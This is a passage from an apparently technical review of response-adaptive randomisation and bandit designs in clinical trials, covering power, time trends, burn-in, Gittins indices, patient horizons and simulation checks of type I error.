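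The power a trial loses therefore depends on how strongly its rule favours the treatment that seems better. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which the Gittins index, a rule that considers later patients as well as the next one, put 88% of 116 patients on the better treatment but had only 24% power, against 90% for equal randomisation. By contrast, Rosenberger and Feifang Hu found that a biased coin aimed at the Rosenberger target matched or slightly exceeded the power of complete randomisation in every case they simulated, with fewer failures.

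Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin wrote the best-known critique in 2011. They simulated the Thall–Wathen rule and concluded that RAR offers patients in the trial little or no benefit. Hongjian Zhu, Rosenberger and Hu wrote a reply, missed the journal's four-week deadline for letters and published it fifteen years later, as Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) explain in *A historical note*. They compared designs at the same power of 80%, which is fairer than comparing them at the same size, because a design that needs more patients may also produce more failures. For success rates of 20% and 35%, they found:

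| Allocation | Patients needed | Share on the control | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 219 | 50% | 159 |
| 2:1 in favour of the drug | 240 | 33% | 168 |
| Thall–Wathen | 218 | 32% | 152 |
| Biased coin (Hu and Zhang) | 210 | 43% | 150 |

The biased coin produces the fewest failures, nine fewer than equal randomisation. But it also enrols nine fewer patients, who would still need treatment outside the trial. For a patient in the trial, the chance of failure falls only from about 73% to 71%. Korn and Freidlin describe the benefit as modest, which seems right for this case.

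The Thall–Wathen row looks suspicious because its split is as uneven as 2:1, yet it seems to need 22 fewer patients. One likely explanation is that the ordinary test gives too many false positives after this rule, which would inflate its apparent power. We can't check this from the table because it doesn't report type I error. The biased coin's saving also looks too large, since the variance formula predicts that a 57:43 split would save about one patient.

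Results again differ by rule when a trial tests several drugs. Wathen and Thall simulated five-arm trials and found that common versions of RAR were much less likely than equal randomisation to pick out the superior treatments. In other simulations, which had three arms, a biased coin with an optimal target raised the power to detect any difference between treatments by 2 to 4 percentage points. A rule can do well on this measure and still be worse at showing that a particular drug works. Bayesian RAR can outperform a multi-arm multi-stage design when only one of the drugs is effective, because it assigns more patients to that drug before any formal decision to drop the others.

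### When patients change during the trial

A time trend is a change in patients or background care that alters outcomes whatever the treatment. It affects all arms alike under fixed randomisation, but under RAR it can make a useless drug look good. Suppose that, on either treatment, 40% of the first 100 patients recover and 60% of the next 100 do, because hospital care improves. The first 100 are split evenly between the drug and the control. The drug happens to be slightly ahead, so 80 of the next 100 get it. Overall, 68 of 130 patients recover on the drug (52%) and 32 of 70 on the control (46%), a difference due entirely to when the patients enrolled.

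Sofía Villar and colleagues measured the damage in simulated two-arm trials of 100 patients, randomised in groups of ten, whose treatments were equally good. They let the success rate rise steadily by anything from 0 to 24 percentage points during the trial. Robertson and colleagues give the resulting type I error for tests with a nominal limit of 5%:

| Rule | No trend | Rise of 24 points |
|---|---|---|
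| Rosenberger target | Just above 5% | Just above 5% |
| Thall–Wathen | About 9% | Almost 15% |
| Forward-looking Gittins (a randomised version of the Gittins index) | 5% | Almost 25% |

Villar's group concluded that only a very large change, of more than 25 percentage points, would seriously inflate the error under the rules that shift patients most. This makes the risk less worrying in a short trial of a stable disease. Proschan and Evans identified settings where it remains a concern, such as platform trials that run for years and trials in epidemics, where both the patients and their care can change within months. Investigators have rarely measured how large such changes are, so planners have little evidence for judging the risk.

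### Remedies and what they cost

A longer burn-in is the most common protection. *Key design considerations for adaptive clinical trials* gives a rule of thumb of at least 20 to 30 patients per arm, but the right length depends on the trial. Pin, Baas and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR*, proposed a formula for two-arm trials. The number of burn-in patients per arm is

½ × 1000n/(n + 1000) × (r + ε)^δ,

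rounded down, with a minimum of two. Here n is the size of the trial, r measures how fast the rule moves away from an equal split, and ε measures how far the final split tends to miss its target. Planners estimate both by simulation. The exponent δ is the difference in success rates divided by √(p0q0 + p1q1), so a small expected difference calls for a longer burn-in.

A test of the formula used ARREST, a trial of ECMO for adults in cardiac arrest, with 86 patients and assumed survival rates of 12% and 37%. For Thompson's rule, r + ε is 0.22 and δ is 0.43, which gives a burn-in of 20 patients per arm. With a burn-in of two per arm, the ordinary test had a type I error of 21%, against a limit of 5%, and 84% of patients were in the better arm. With 20 per arm, the error was still 14%, and the share in the better arm fell to 74%. A more conservative standard test reduced the error to 2.7%, but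 its power was 66%, compared with 80% under equal randomisation.

Pin and colleagues also conclude that their formula strikes a better balance than a fixed burn-in of a third of the trial per arm. That comparison needs checking because, for one design in their second example, lengthening the burn-in from 120 to 124 patients per arm appears to raise power from 68% to 82%, far too much for so small a change.

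Tang, Baas and colleagues (2026), in *A burn-in(g) question*, calculated the exact error rates of tests in two-arm trials of up to 240 patients that used Thompson's rule. The commonly used tests gave too many false positives even when burn-in took up more than half of the trial. They recommend exact tests, which take account of every sequence of assignments and outcomes that the rule could have produced. The version that generally had the most power considers only possible trials with the same total number of successes as the real one, and rejects the null hypothesis only if the observed difference is among the most extreme few per cent of the differences in those trials. This controls type I error whatever success rate the two arms share, but it assumes that the rate stays constant, so it doesn't protect against a time trend.

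A re-randomisation test does protect against time trends. Statisticians keep the patients' outcomes in their original order and rerun the allocation rule many times, as if the treatments made no difference. The p-value is the share of reruns that favour the new treatment at least as strongly as the real trial did. In the ECMO trial, which is small enough to work out by hand, the outcomes were one survival, one death and then ten survivals. If ECMO had no effect, the urn would still have assigned all eleven survivors to it with probability 2/39, or 5.1%. That is above the usual one-sided limit of 2.5%, even though all eleven patients on ECMO survived and the only patient given the alternative died. The urn favoured one treatment so strongly that a long run of it was not very surprising. In general, the test loses the most power when the allocation odds swing widely.

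Statisticians can instead use a stratified analysis, which compares patients only with others who enrolled while the odds were the same. In the example of improving hospital care, the drug and the control have identical recovery rates within each hundred patients, so the false difference disappears. But this analysis is less efficient, because a period in which 95% of patients got the drug adds almost nothing to the comparison. Korn and Freidlin showed that a trial with this analysis may need more patients and may put more of them on the worse treatment, which defeats the purpose of RAR. Adding the trend to a regression model can also work, but only if the model describes the trend's shape correctly, and it also loses power.

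Planners can also prevent extreme splits by setting a minimum chance of assignment to every arm. This allows standard tests to work in large trials, but it guarantees that some people will get a treatment that already looks worse. Kundu, Dey and Biswas (2026), in *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure*, proved that rules without an explicit minimum can have a similar drawback. If the odds of assignment are a fixed, smooth function of the difference between the arms' average results, and never reach zero, the number of patients on the worse treatment grows in proportion to the size of the trial. A rule that always picks the treatment currently ahead can avoid this, but then doctors can predict the next assignment and may choose whom to enrol accordingly. As a compromise, Kundu and colleagues suggest making assignment less random as evidence accumulates.

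In trials of several drugs, planners often fix the control arm's share of patients, for example at 20%, and adapt only the split among the drugs. Such rules are much less vulnerable to time trends, and they keep enough control patients for a sound comparison with each drug. However, patients in the control arm gain nothing from the adaptation, and in a two-arm trial a fixed control share would leave no split to adapt.

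None of these measures removes all the bias in the estimates. An arm that has bad luck early gets fewer patients, so later results do less to correct the early ones, and its success rate tends to look too low. Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, found that this bias is usually small, and that the simplest unbiased estimate has such a large error that it is hardly an improvement. Rules that produce more extreme splits can cause more bias, but researchers seldom measure it. Song and colleagues reviewed 36 studies, and only eight of the 35 for which bias was relevant measured it, compared with 26 of the 32 for which power was relevant.

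### Where RAR earns its place

For a confirmatory trial of two treatments, Thall and colleagues prefer fixed randomisation with group sequential stopping, and the numerical evidence mostly supports this choice. The statistician Christopher Jennison found that RAR with early stopping puts fewer patients on the worse treatment than RAR alone. But he also pointed out that a fixed 3:2 split with early stopping may do about as well. This design doesn't require updating the randomisation odds, and it avoids the problem RAR has with time trends.

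The case for RAR is stronger in exploratory trials of several drugs or doses, where the aim is to find the best one and test it again later. Robertson and colleagues list features common to six such trials, including a burn-in, updates in groups, early stopping, and a control share at least as large as equal randomisation would give. The trials also used more elaborate rules than Thompson's original. Outcomes must arrive while patients are still enrolling, although simulations suggest that a trial loses little power if more than 60% of outcomes are available when enrolment ends.

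Some critics also object on ethical grounds. The usual defence of randomisation is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better, and that uncertainty seems to be gone when a trial gives one drug to three patients in four. The usual answer is that equipoise concerns disagreement among doctors as a whole, who may remain divided long after the odds in one trial have moved. That answer is convincing when the allocation is 60:40 but harder to accept at 95:5, when the few patients still joining the other arm add little evidence.

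## Deciding how far ahead the design should plan

Most of the rules in the previous section are myopic. They set the next patient's odds of getting each treatment from past results alone, ignoring what that patient's outcome will teach doctors about treating later ones. A forward-looking rule also takes this into account, so its planners have to choose a patient horizon, which is the number of patients, during and after the trial, whose outcomes the design is meant to improve. The statisticians Frank Anscombe and Theodore Colton introduced the idea independently in 1963, as Berry (2025) recounts in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*.

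### How large a trial the horizon justifies

In the simplest model, N patients need one of two treatments. The trial puts n patients in each arm, and doctors then give the other N − 2n whichever treatment had the better average result, however small its lead. Suppose one treatment is better by δ, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The observed difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n), so it points the wrong way with probability Φ(−(δ/σ)√(n/2)). The n patients in the worse arm get the worse treatment for certain, and the patients outside the trial get it if the result is wrong. The expected number who get it is therefore

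n + (N − 2n)·Φ(−(δ/σ)√(n/2)).

A larger trial increases the first term and reduces the second. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, the figures are:

| Patients per arm | Chance of a wrong result | Given the worse treatment, N = 1,000 | Given the worse treatment, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (doctors pick at random) | 50% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 7.9% | 163 | 871 |
| 280 | 0.9% | 284 | 365 |
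| 392 | 0.3% | 393 | 416 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 500 | 507 |

The best trial size is near 100 patients per arm for a patient population of 1,000 and near 280 for a population of 10,000. The conventional calculation leaves out population size and gives about 392 patients per arm for 80% power, which would be best for a population of about 36,000. With a population of 1,000, enrolling every patient in the trial does no better than running no trial, since half of them get the worse treatment either way. *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* calls this the "trial benefit paradox".

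These figures assume that the planners know how much better one treatment is, but not which one. The best n then grows slowly with the population, reaching only about 485 per arm for a population of 100,000. But the difference could be tiny, and a larger population makes smaller differences worth finding. *Choosing sample size for a clinical trial using decision analysis* (Cheng, Su and Berry, 2003) showed that when the success rates are uncertain, the best n grows in proportion to the square root of the population size. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) extended the result to many other kinds of outcome.

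Suppose doctors know that the standard treatment helps half of patients and consider every success rate for the new one equally likely. Stallard's formula then gives an opening stage of √N patients, all on the new treatment. For N = 100 it gives 10, and the exact answer is 9. If both rates are unknown, the formula gives √(N/2) patients per arm. The opening stage can be smaller if planners can pause to learn twice instead of once. Cheng and colleagues found numerically that it then grows only as the cube root of N when one treatment's success rate is known.

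Berry and Eick (1995), in *Adaptive Assignment Versus Balanced Randomization in Clinical-Trials*, compared balanced randomisation with four adaptive rules, with the aim of treating patients well both in and out of the trial. How much an adaptive rule can add depends on N, the total number of patients in and out of the trial. If all success rates seem equally likely for both treatments, someone who knew the better one from the start would expect 66.7% of patients to recover. With N = 10,000, a fixed trial of 71 patients per arm, followed by the apparent winner for everyone else, gives 6,620 expected successes. Knowing the better treatment from the start would add only 47. With N = 100, the best fixed trial has six patients per arm and gives 62.6 expected successes of a possible 66.7, which leaves proportionally more to gain.

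Berry draws a similar distinction between common and rare diseases. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 Americans a year, and a large randomised trial may be close to the best design for it. Tay–Sachs disease affects fewer than 50 American newborns a year. Berry would give a new treatment for it to every available patient until the death rate showed that it was no improvement.

### Choosing for one patient at a time

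A fixed trial separates learning from treatment. If doctors can make a new choice of treatment for each patient, they face what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler with several machines must decide whether to stay with the one that has paid best or try another that might pay more.

Suppose treatment A works for half of patients, and doctors know this. They know nothing about treatment B, so they start with a uniform prior. There are two patients, and doctors will see the first one's outcome before they treat the second. If both get A, the expected number of successes is 1. If the first gets B, it works with probability 1/2. After a success, the posterior mean for B is 2/3, so the second patient should get B too. After a failure it is 1/3, so the second should get A. The expected number of successes is

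1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1.083.

Trying B first remains the better plan even if A is slightly more promising. If A works for 52% of patients, a myopic rule gives A to both patients, for an expected 1.04 successes, while starting with B gives 1.093. The two plans tie when A works for 5/9 (about 55.6%) of patients. When A's success rate is between 50% and 55.6%, starting with B slightly lowers the first patient's chance of success to improve the second's.

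The general method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last patient. That patient's result can't inform any later choice, so the best treatment is the one with the higher posterior mean. The computer finds this treatment for every possible set of earlier results. It then uses those answers to find the best choice for the second-to-last patient, and continues back to the first.

Berry gives an example with four patients and two unknown treatments. If the first treatment succeeds once and then fails once, both treatments have a posterior mean of 1/2, but the third patient should get the untried one because its result will be more informative. Under the best strategy, treatment succeeds for 55.6% of the four patients on average, compared with 50% under any plan that ignores the results. With 100 patients, the best strategy raises the success rate to 64.9%, which is about two more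 successes than under the best fixed trial.

The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of treatments. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives a formula for the number of evaluations needed to plan a trial. For three treatments and 100 patients, the total is about 1.1 billion, which a modern computer can handle easily. For a trial simulated later in the paper, with four treatments and 423 patients, it would be about 23 quadrillion.

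### The Gittins index

In 1974 John Gittins and David Jones published a way to avoid this problem. They gave each treatment a score, now called the Gittins index, which depends only on that treatment's own results. The score is the success rate that a fully known alternative would need to be equally attractive. In the two-patient example, B's score is 5/9.

To calculate the score, the computer compares every rule for when to abandon the treatment and finds the highest ratio of expected successes to expected patients treated. For B, the best rule is to stop after a failure. The first patient contributes 1/2 of an expected success. The second gets B only if the first succeeds, which happens half the time, and then succeeds with probability 2/3, adding 1/3. The expected total is 5/6 of a success from 3/2 patients, a ratio of 5/9.

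Doctors then give each patient the treatment with the highest index. Gittins and Jones proved that this is the best strategy if the series of patients never ends and a success with each patient counts d times as much as a success with the previous one, where d is a constant slightly below 1. With d = 0.99, the 101st patient counts for about 37% as much as the first. Stallard and colleagues describe another interpretation that avoids valuing later patients less, which seems hard to defend ethically. In this interpretation, every patient counts equally, and after each one there is a 1% chance that a new treatment arrives and makes the comparison obsolete. The expected horizon is then 100 patients.

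For a trial with a known end, statisticians use a related score, the Whittle index, which also depends on how many patients remain. It is not guaranteed to be optimal, but it usually comes close. Tables in Villar and colleagues give these values, all starting from a uniform prior:

| Patients still to treat | Untested treatment | 1 success in 3 patients | 5 successes in 10 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
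| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 40 | 0.811 | 0.607 | 0.608 |
| 80 | 0.856 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| No fixed end, d = 0.99 (Gittins) | 0.870 | 0.673 | 0.650 |

With 80 patients left, the rule ranks a treatment that has helped one of three patients above one that has helped five of ten, because doctors still know so little about the first. With 40 left, the ranking has just reversed. For the last patient, each treatment's index is its posterior mean.

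Both indices pick a single treatment for each patient, without randomisation. The forward-looking Gittins rule restores randomisation by allocating treatments to patients in blocks. Before each block, the computer works out every possible sequence of results in the block if the index were followed one patient at a time. It then averages how often each treatment would be chosen across those sequences, and uses that average as the chance that each patient in the block gets that treatment.

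Suppose one patient has recovered on A and nobody has tried B. A's index is 0.910 and B's is 0.870, so the index rule would give A to the first patient in a block of two. With probability 2/3, that patient would recover and the second would also get A. Otherwise, A's index would fall to 0.784 and the second would get B. An average of 1⅔ of the two patients would get A, so each of them is given A with probability 83%.

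In the simulations by Robertson and colleagues where the arms had success rates of 25% and 35%, this rule with blocks of ten averaged 66 successes in 200 patients, one more than Thompson's rule. It also had a slightly smaller chance of a large imbalance towards the worse arm, at 10%.

### Successes gained and power lost

Villar and colleagues simulated a two-arm trial of 148 patients, with success rates of 30% on the control and 50% on the new treatment. They chose that size so that equal randomisation would have about 80% power with a one-sided type I error limit of 5%.

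| Rule | Average successes | Share on the better arm | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 59.2 | 50% | 81% |
| Thall–Wathen, c = i/(2n) | 64.9 | 69% | 80% |
| Gittins index with random noise added | 65.5 | 71% | 79% |
| Myopic (highest posterior mean) | 67.8 | 78% | 23% |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 86% | 36% |
| Whittle index | 70.7 | 88% | 28% |
| Everyone on the better arm | 74.0 | 100% | – |

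Planning ahead helps the patients in the trial. The myopic rule abandoned the better treatment in 17% of simulations, while the Gittins index did so in fewer than 1% and came within four successes of the maximum. But the index left only about 19 patients on the control, too few for a reliable comparison. The bias against this weaker arm was also large, with an average observed success rate of 23% instead of 30%.

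The randomised rules look like a good compromise, with five or six extra successes and little loss of power. Their type I error was above 6%, though, which slightly inflates their power.

Whether the Gittins index is worth its loss of power depends on what happens after the trial. It gains 11 successes over equal randomisation, but it is 44.5 percentage points less likely to produce a significant result. If doctors adopt the new treatment only when the result is significant, each later patient loses on average 0.445 × 0.20, or about 0.09 of a success, and more than about 124 later patients would cancel out the gain inside the trial. If doctors instead adopt whichever treatment the index favoured by the end of the trial, the low power has almost no effect on later patients, because the index rarely ends up favouring the worse one.

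### Why trials rarely use these designs

In 2015 Villar and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet applied a bandit model to an actual clinical trial. They quoted the statistician Peter Armitage, who had suggested thirty years earlier that either the theorists had "got hold of the wrong problem" or trialists had culpably ignored their work. Berry counts scores of trials that used methods motivated by bandit problems. However, the best known of them, such as the breast cancer trial I-SPY 2, set the odds of assigning each treatment from current posterior probabilities and do not calculate an optimal plan for future patients. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) still describes a continual hesitance to use bandit methods. Yagouti, Degenne and Kaufmann (2026) write in *On Response-Adaptive Targeting Strategies for Multi-Treatment Experiments* that equal randomisation remains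 the standard in confirmatory trials.

Low power is the most obvious reason. A sponsor has little to gain from a trial that treats its participants well but has only a one-in-three chance of satisfying a regulator. Designs that optimise for a patient horizon can also accept useless drugs far too often. In an example from Stallard and colleagues, their formula gives a sample size of 102 patients, close to the exact optimum of 95. A trial of that size has 99.9% power but a type I error of 39%. The model doesn't penalise this because it assumes that adopting a drug no better than the alternative does patients no harm. Regulators disagree, since a new drug may be more expensive and have side effects that the trial was too small to find.

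Index rules are also predictable, so doctors who know the results so far can work out which treatment comes next and choose whom to enrol accordingly. The forward-looking rule makes the next treatment harder to predict, but if one treatment is far enough ahead, every possible history in the block leads to the same choice and the assignment becomes certain. The forward-looking rule is also especially vulnerable to time trends.

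Delayed outcomes may be the hardest obstacle for bandit designs. The standard theory requires each patient's outcome before the next patient is treated. If outcomes take six months and 20 patients enrol each month, 120 people will have been assigned before the first result arrives, which is most of a 148-patient trial. Berry's early report *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials* offered a strategy that planners could modify for delayed responses, but even a modified strategy can't use outcomes that haven't been observed yet. Bandit designs therefore suit diseases with quick outcomes or slow recruitment.

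Computation is less of an obstacle to planning ahead than it used to be. Designers need to calculate a Gittins index table only once, before the trial, and can use it for any number of treatments. Computers can also easily find the exact optimal design for a trial with two arms and a few hundred patients.

Even with all these problems solved, people would still disagree about whose benefit counts. The Belmont Report, the standard American statement of research ethics, treats research and medical practice as separate activities and defines research by its contribution to general knowledge. Berry considers this outdated and argues that treating a patient well inside a trial matters as much as treating one well afterwards. This principle is reasonable, but it doesn't justify bandit designs for every disease. If every patient counts equally and nearly all of them come after the trial, future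 patients' interest in a convincing answer outweighs participants' interest in getting the better arm. The principle favours participants mainly when the disease is rare because, as *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* argues, the trial may then include a substantial share of everyone who has the disease.

### Getting the power back

For trials with several drugs, Villar and colleagues proposed a simple fix, the controlled Gittins rule. In a trial with K arms, one patient in every K joins the control, and the Gittins index chooses among the drugs for the rest. They tested it with four arms and 423 patients. One drug worked for 50% of patients, while the other two drugs and the control worked for 30%. Equal randomisation had 81% power and 148 successes. The plain Gittins index raised successes to 198 but cut power to 43%. The controlled version improved on equal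 randomisation in both measures, with 182 successes and 93% power.

The control group still got a quarter of the patients, and the best drug got 64% instead of 25%. But researchers learn little about the other drugs, which would matter if they wanted to know whether the second-best one also worked.

The same researchers simulated a rare-disease trial with 80 patients and four arms, with success rates of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Equal randomisation averaged 36 successes and had 30% power. The Whittle index averaged almost 43 successes but had 10% power, while the controlled Gittins rule averaged 38 successes and had 35% power. When even the conventional design will probably fail to detect a benefit, giving up power for six or seven more successes is much easier to justify.

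Fixing the control arm's share of patients does not help in a two-arm trial, so planners need other ways to protect power. They can build a minimum level of power into the optimisation, as in one forward-looking design that Robertson and colleagues cite, or use a rule that shifts patients less sharply. *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-Arm Clinical Trials* reports a simulated 450-patient redesign of Sepsicool, a trial of cooling for patients with septic shock. One rule, which adjusted the odds for a patient characteristic as well as for past outcomes, reduced expected failures from 119 to 107, while power fell only from 91% to 88%. It still left about a third of patients on the less effective option. Planners can also change the statistical test. *A novel statistical test for treatment differences in clinical trials* (Barnett, Villar and colleagues, 2021) describes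 one based on the allocation probabilities, which markedly improved power in simulations.

### Putting a number on N

All these designs depend on N, the number of people to plan for, which nobody knows. Stallard and colleagues discuss a trial of a vaccine against Hib, a bacterial infection, in Navajo infants. About 5,400 Navajo children were born each year, and the planners chose a horizon of 20 years, so N was 108,000. The best trial under a simplified version of the model had 3,162 children on the vaccine and 1,585 on placebo. With a five-year horizon, the square-root rule would roughly halve both numbers. Neither horizon is obviously right, because the right one depends on when a better vaccine will replace this one.

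The square root makes the best trial size less sensitive to errors in N, but large errors still matter. In the first table, planners who expect 1,000 patients but have 10,000 will give 871 people the worse treatment instead of 365. If they expect 10,000 but have 1,000, they will give it to 284 instead of 163. In the health-economic example in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, the best plan for fewer than about 3,000 patients is to run no trial and approve the treatment on prior belief alone. A sponsor who could choose N could therefore influence whether it had to run a trial.

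Planners can give N a probability distribution instead of a single value. In *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited*, Jobjörnsson and Christensen (2017) solved some such cases exactly for trials that can stop after any pair of patients. They also dropped the assumption that everyone outside the trial waits for its result. In practice, most patients get the standard treatment in the meantime, so each month of delay harms them only if the new treatment is better. The stopping limits therefore differ for the two treatments.

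The assumption that doctors will follow the apparent winner, however narrow its lead, may matter more than N. In the earlier example, the population was 10,000 and the treatments differed by 0.2 standard deviations. If the new treatment is the better one but doctors will switch to it only after a significant result, the best trial has about 815 patients per arm. That is nearly three times the 280 that was best under the original model, and more than twice the size of the conventional trial, which seemed too large under that model.

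## Testing the design by simulation before the first patient

Statisticians can use formulas to calculate the error rate and power of a fixed trial or a simple group sequential one. Many adaptive designs have no such formula, because each interim result changes which data the trial collects next. Planners therefore write the design as a computer program and run it on thousands of simulated patients before they enrol a real one.

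### Running virtual trials

In an earlier example, planners expected a drug to raise recovery from 50% to 65% and scheduled an interim analysis halfway through. To simulate one trial, the computer gives each control patient a 50% chance of recovering and each patient on the drug a 65% chance, applies the adaptation rule at the interim analysis, and runs the final test. The share of simulated trials that end in a significant result estimates the power. To estimate the type I error rate, the planners give both arms the same recovery rate and count how often the trial still finds a benefit.

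In the FDA draft, ICH asks planners to start from the questions they need to answer by simulation. They should also include a well-understood benchmark, such as a fixed or group sequential trial. A power of 90% is a poor argument for an adaptive design if a fixed trial with the same number of patients as the adaptive design's average would have 91%.

The planners then choose scenarios, each combining a treatment effect with values for the nuisance parameters, quantities that affect the results but that the trial is not trying to measure, such as how widely patients' outcomes vary. Scenarios should also cover different rates of dropout and recruitment, since fast recruitment means fewer results are available to guide adaptations. ICH expects sponsors to justify the range of scenarios using earlier trials, publications or expert opinion.

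For each scenario, planners generally report the type I error or power, the expected size and duration of the trial, the bias and typical error of the estimated effect, and how often its confidence interval contains the true value. Averages can mislead, because a trial that stops at 170 patients half the time and grows to 780 the other half averages 475 patients, but the sponsor must be ready to pay for 780.

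Designers must also define power if a trial tests several drugs. Robertson and colleagues distinguish the probabilities of detecting one particular effective drug, at least one effective drug, and all the effective drugs. If three drugs work and a trial has an independent 80% chance of detecting each, it has a 99% chance of detecting at least one but only a 51% chance of detecting all three.

ICH lists eleven items for the simulation report. The sponsor has to describe the questions, designs, scenarios and results, and explain how the program generates patients and why that number of repetitions was chosen. If the software is custom-made, the sponsor also supplies the commented code, an example of how to run it, and the seed, which is the number that starts the random-number generator. A reviewer who uses the same seed gets the same virtual patients.

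The report must also describe a few individual simulated trials from start to finish. For a design that can change its sample size, these might include two trials that were enlarged, one that succeeded and one that failed. Such examples show doctors and committee members what they would have to do under the rule, which a table of averages can't show.

### How many repetitions are enough

A simulated error rate is itself an estimate. If the true rate is p and the computer runs R virtual trials, the standard error of the estimate (the Monte Carlo error) is √(p(1 − p)/R). For a true rate of 2.5%:

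| Virtual trials | Standard error, percentage points | Range containing 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 1.5% to 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 2.2% to 2.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 2.4% to 2.6% |

ICH therefore suggests that planners may need 100,000 or more repetitions per scenario to estimate the type I error rate. With only 1,000, a design whose true error rate is 3% would appear to meet a 2.5% limit about one time in five. Power estimates can be less precise, since the difference between 80% and 80.5% matters little. With 10,000 repetitions, they are accurate to within about 0.8 percentage points.

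### Gaps between the scenarios

Running more repetitions of a simulation does not show how a design would perform in scenarios that were not simulated. ICH accepts that planners cannot simulate every set of nuisance parameters, even for the simplest designs, and expects additional justification for designs that rely on simulation to establish their type I error. Regulators used to be more sceptical. Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2022), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, recount that a panel at a 2009 statistics forum repeated the view that simulation could not prove control of type I error. In an FDA programme for complex designs, regulators asked for more simulations or scenarios in three of five case studies.

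Yang and colleagues examined a design, modelled on a published one, that tests one drug in four groups of 35 patients. Its statistical model assumes that the groups are probably alike, so good results in one group raise the estimates for the others. The false positive rate is low if the drug works in none of the groups. But if the drug works very well in one group and not at all in the other three, the model raises the estimates for those three too. For some combinations of success rates, the upper bound on the probability of at least one false positive reached 60%.

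Planners also use simulation to choose the design, which can unintentionally make this problem worse. *A Markov Decision Process for Response-Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2021), for instance, recommends simulating a grid of settings for an allocation rule and keeping those with acceptable power and patient outcomes. This is sensible, but a design tuned on certain scenarios will tend to look its best in them, so the final check should include others.

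Exact calculation avoids Monte Carlo error, and Tang and colleagues applied it to Thompson's rule. For a two-arm trial with yes-or-no outcomes, a computer can add up the probabilities of every possible result. As with dynamic programming, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of arms, so the method suits small trials.

Even an exact calculation of type I error depends on the assumed success rates. In a 50-patient example from *A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025), a standard large-sample test had a type I error of 4.9% when both treatments worked for 10% of patients, but 6.4%, above the 5% limit, when both worked for 30%. An exact test stayed below 5% at both rates.

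Planners can also simulate a fine grid of scenarios and reason about what happens between the points. In a fixed two-arm trial, a false positive is less likely when the drug is worse than the control than when the two are equal, so simulating the case where they are equal covers every worse drug too. ICH mentions such monotonicity arguments as a way to justify a grid, but they often fail for complicated designs, as the four-group example shows.

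### Proof by simulation

Yang and colleagues found a way to cover the gaps without assuming that the error rate moves in one direction. If two assumed success rates are close together, they produce nearly the same data, so no rule, however complicated, can have very different error rates under the two.

For a test statistic that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, suppose the type I error is a at one point. At a distance v from that point it is at most

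a^(1 − 1/q) × exp((q − 1)v²/2)

for any q of 1 or more, and the statisticians use whichever q gives the lowest bound. Take an ordinary test with a 2.5% limit and a drug that is worse than the control by a quarter of a standard error. The type I error is 1.36%. With q = 11.7, the formula gives a bound of 2.73% for a drug that equals the control, where the true figure is 2.5%. Starting from a closer point would shrink the difference.

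The statisticians divide the whole region into small tiles and simulate the design at one point in each. They add a margin for Monte Carlo error and use the formula to extend the result to the edges of the tile. They can also choose a threshold for the final test that keeps the error within 2.5% in every tile.

They applied this to a design that an FDA official had suggested, with three drugs, a control and up to 800 patients. The design could drop drugs at interim analyses and used a model that shared information between arms. They let the success rate in each of the four arms range from about 27% to 73%. Using small tiles only where the error was high, they needed 38.6 million tiles and 960 billion virtual trials, which took five days on one graphics processor.

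The worst case, which planners might well have missed, occurred when the control and two of the drugs worked for about 62% of patients and the third drug for only 27%. The bad drug made the arms look dissimilar, so the model shared less information between them, and a drug no better than the control was more likely to pass if it had lucky results. The guarantee is strict only within the region the planners chose to cover, and when the third drug's success rate fell below 27%, outside that region, the error rose to about 3.1%.

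The method also requires hundreds of billions of virtual trials for only four unknown rates, and each additional rate multiplies the work. The proof assumes a statistical model for the patients, and the model in this example left out time trends.

### Rules produced by training

The rules so far are formulas that people wrote. A learned design policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that is trained to choose the next experiment. Simulation is then used both to train the policy and to test it.

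In *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021), Foster, Ivanova and colleagues trained such networks for scientific experiments in general. In each practice run, the computer first draws a hidden truth from the prior, such as the positions of two signal sources. The network picks a place to measure, the simulator supplies a reading, and the network uses all the readings so far to pick the next place. After the last reading, the computer scores the sequence of measurements by how much better the hidden truth explains the readings than other possibilities drawn from the prior. It then adjusts the network to raise the average score.

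Because the score covers the whole sequence, the policy can take later measurements into account. In a small test with one source on a line and two measurements, a myopic rule measured first at the centre, the most informative place for a single reading. The network measured first off-centre, which left it better placed for the second measurement.

With two sources and 30 measurements, the network gained at least 10.9 units of information on average, compared with about 9 each for a fixed plan and a method that recalculated the best next step each time. The network chose all 30 measurements in 0.05 seconds, while the recalculating method took two and a half hours. Sixteen separately trained networks performed almost equally well. However, the tests drew their true values from the same model used in training, so they show how well the method works when the simulator is right.

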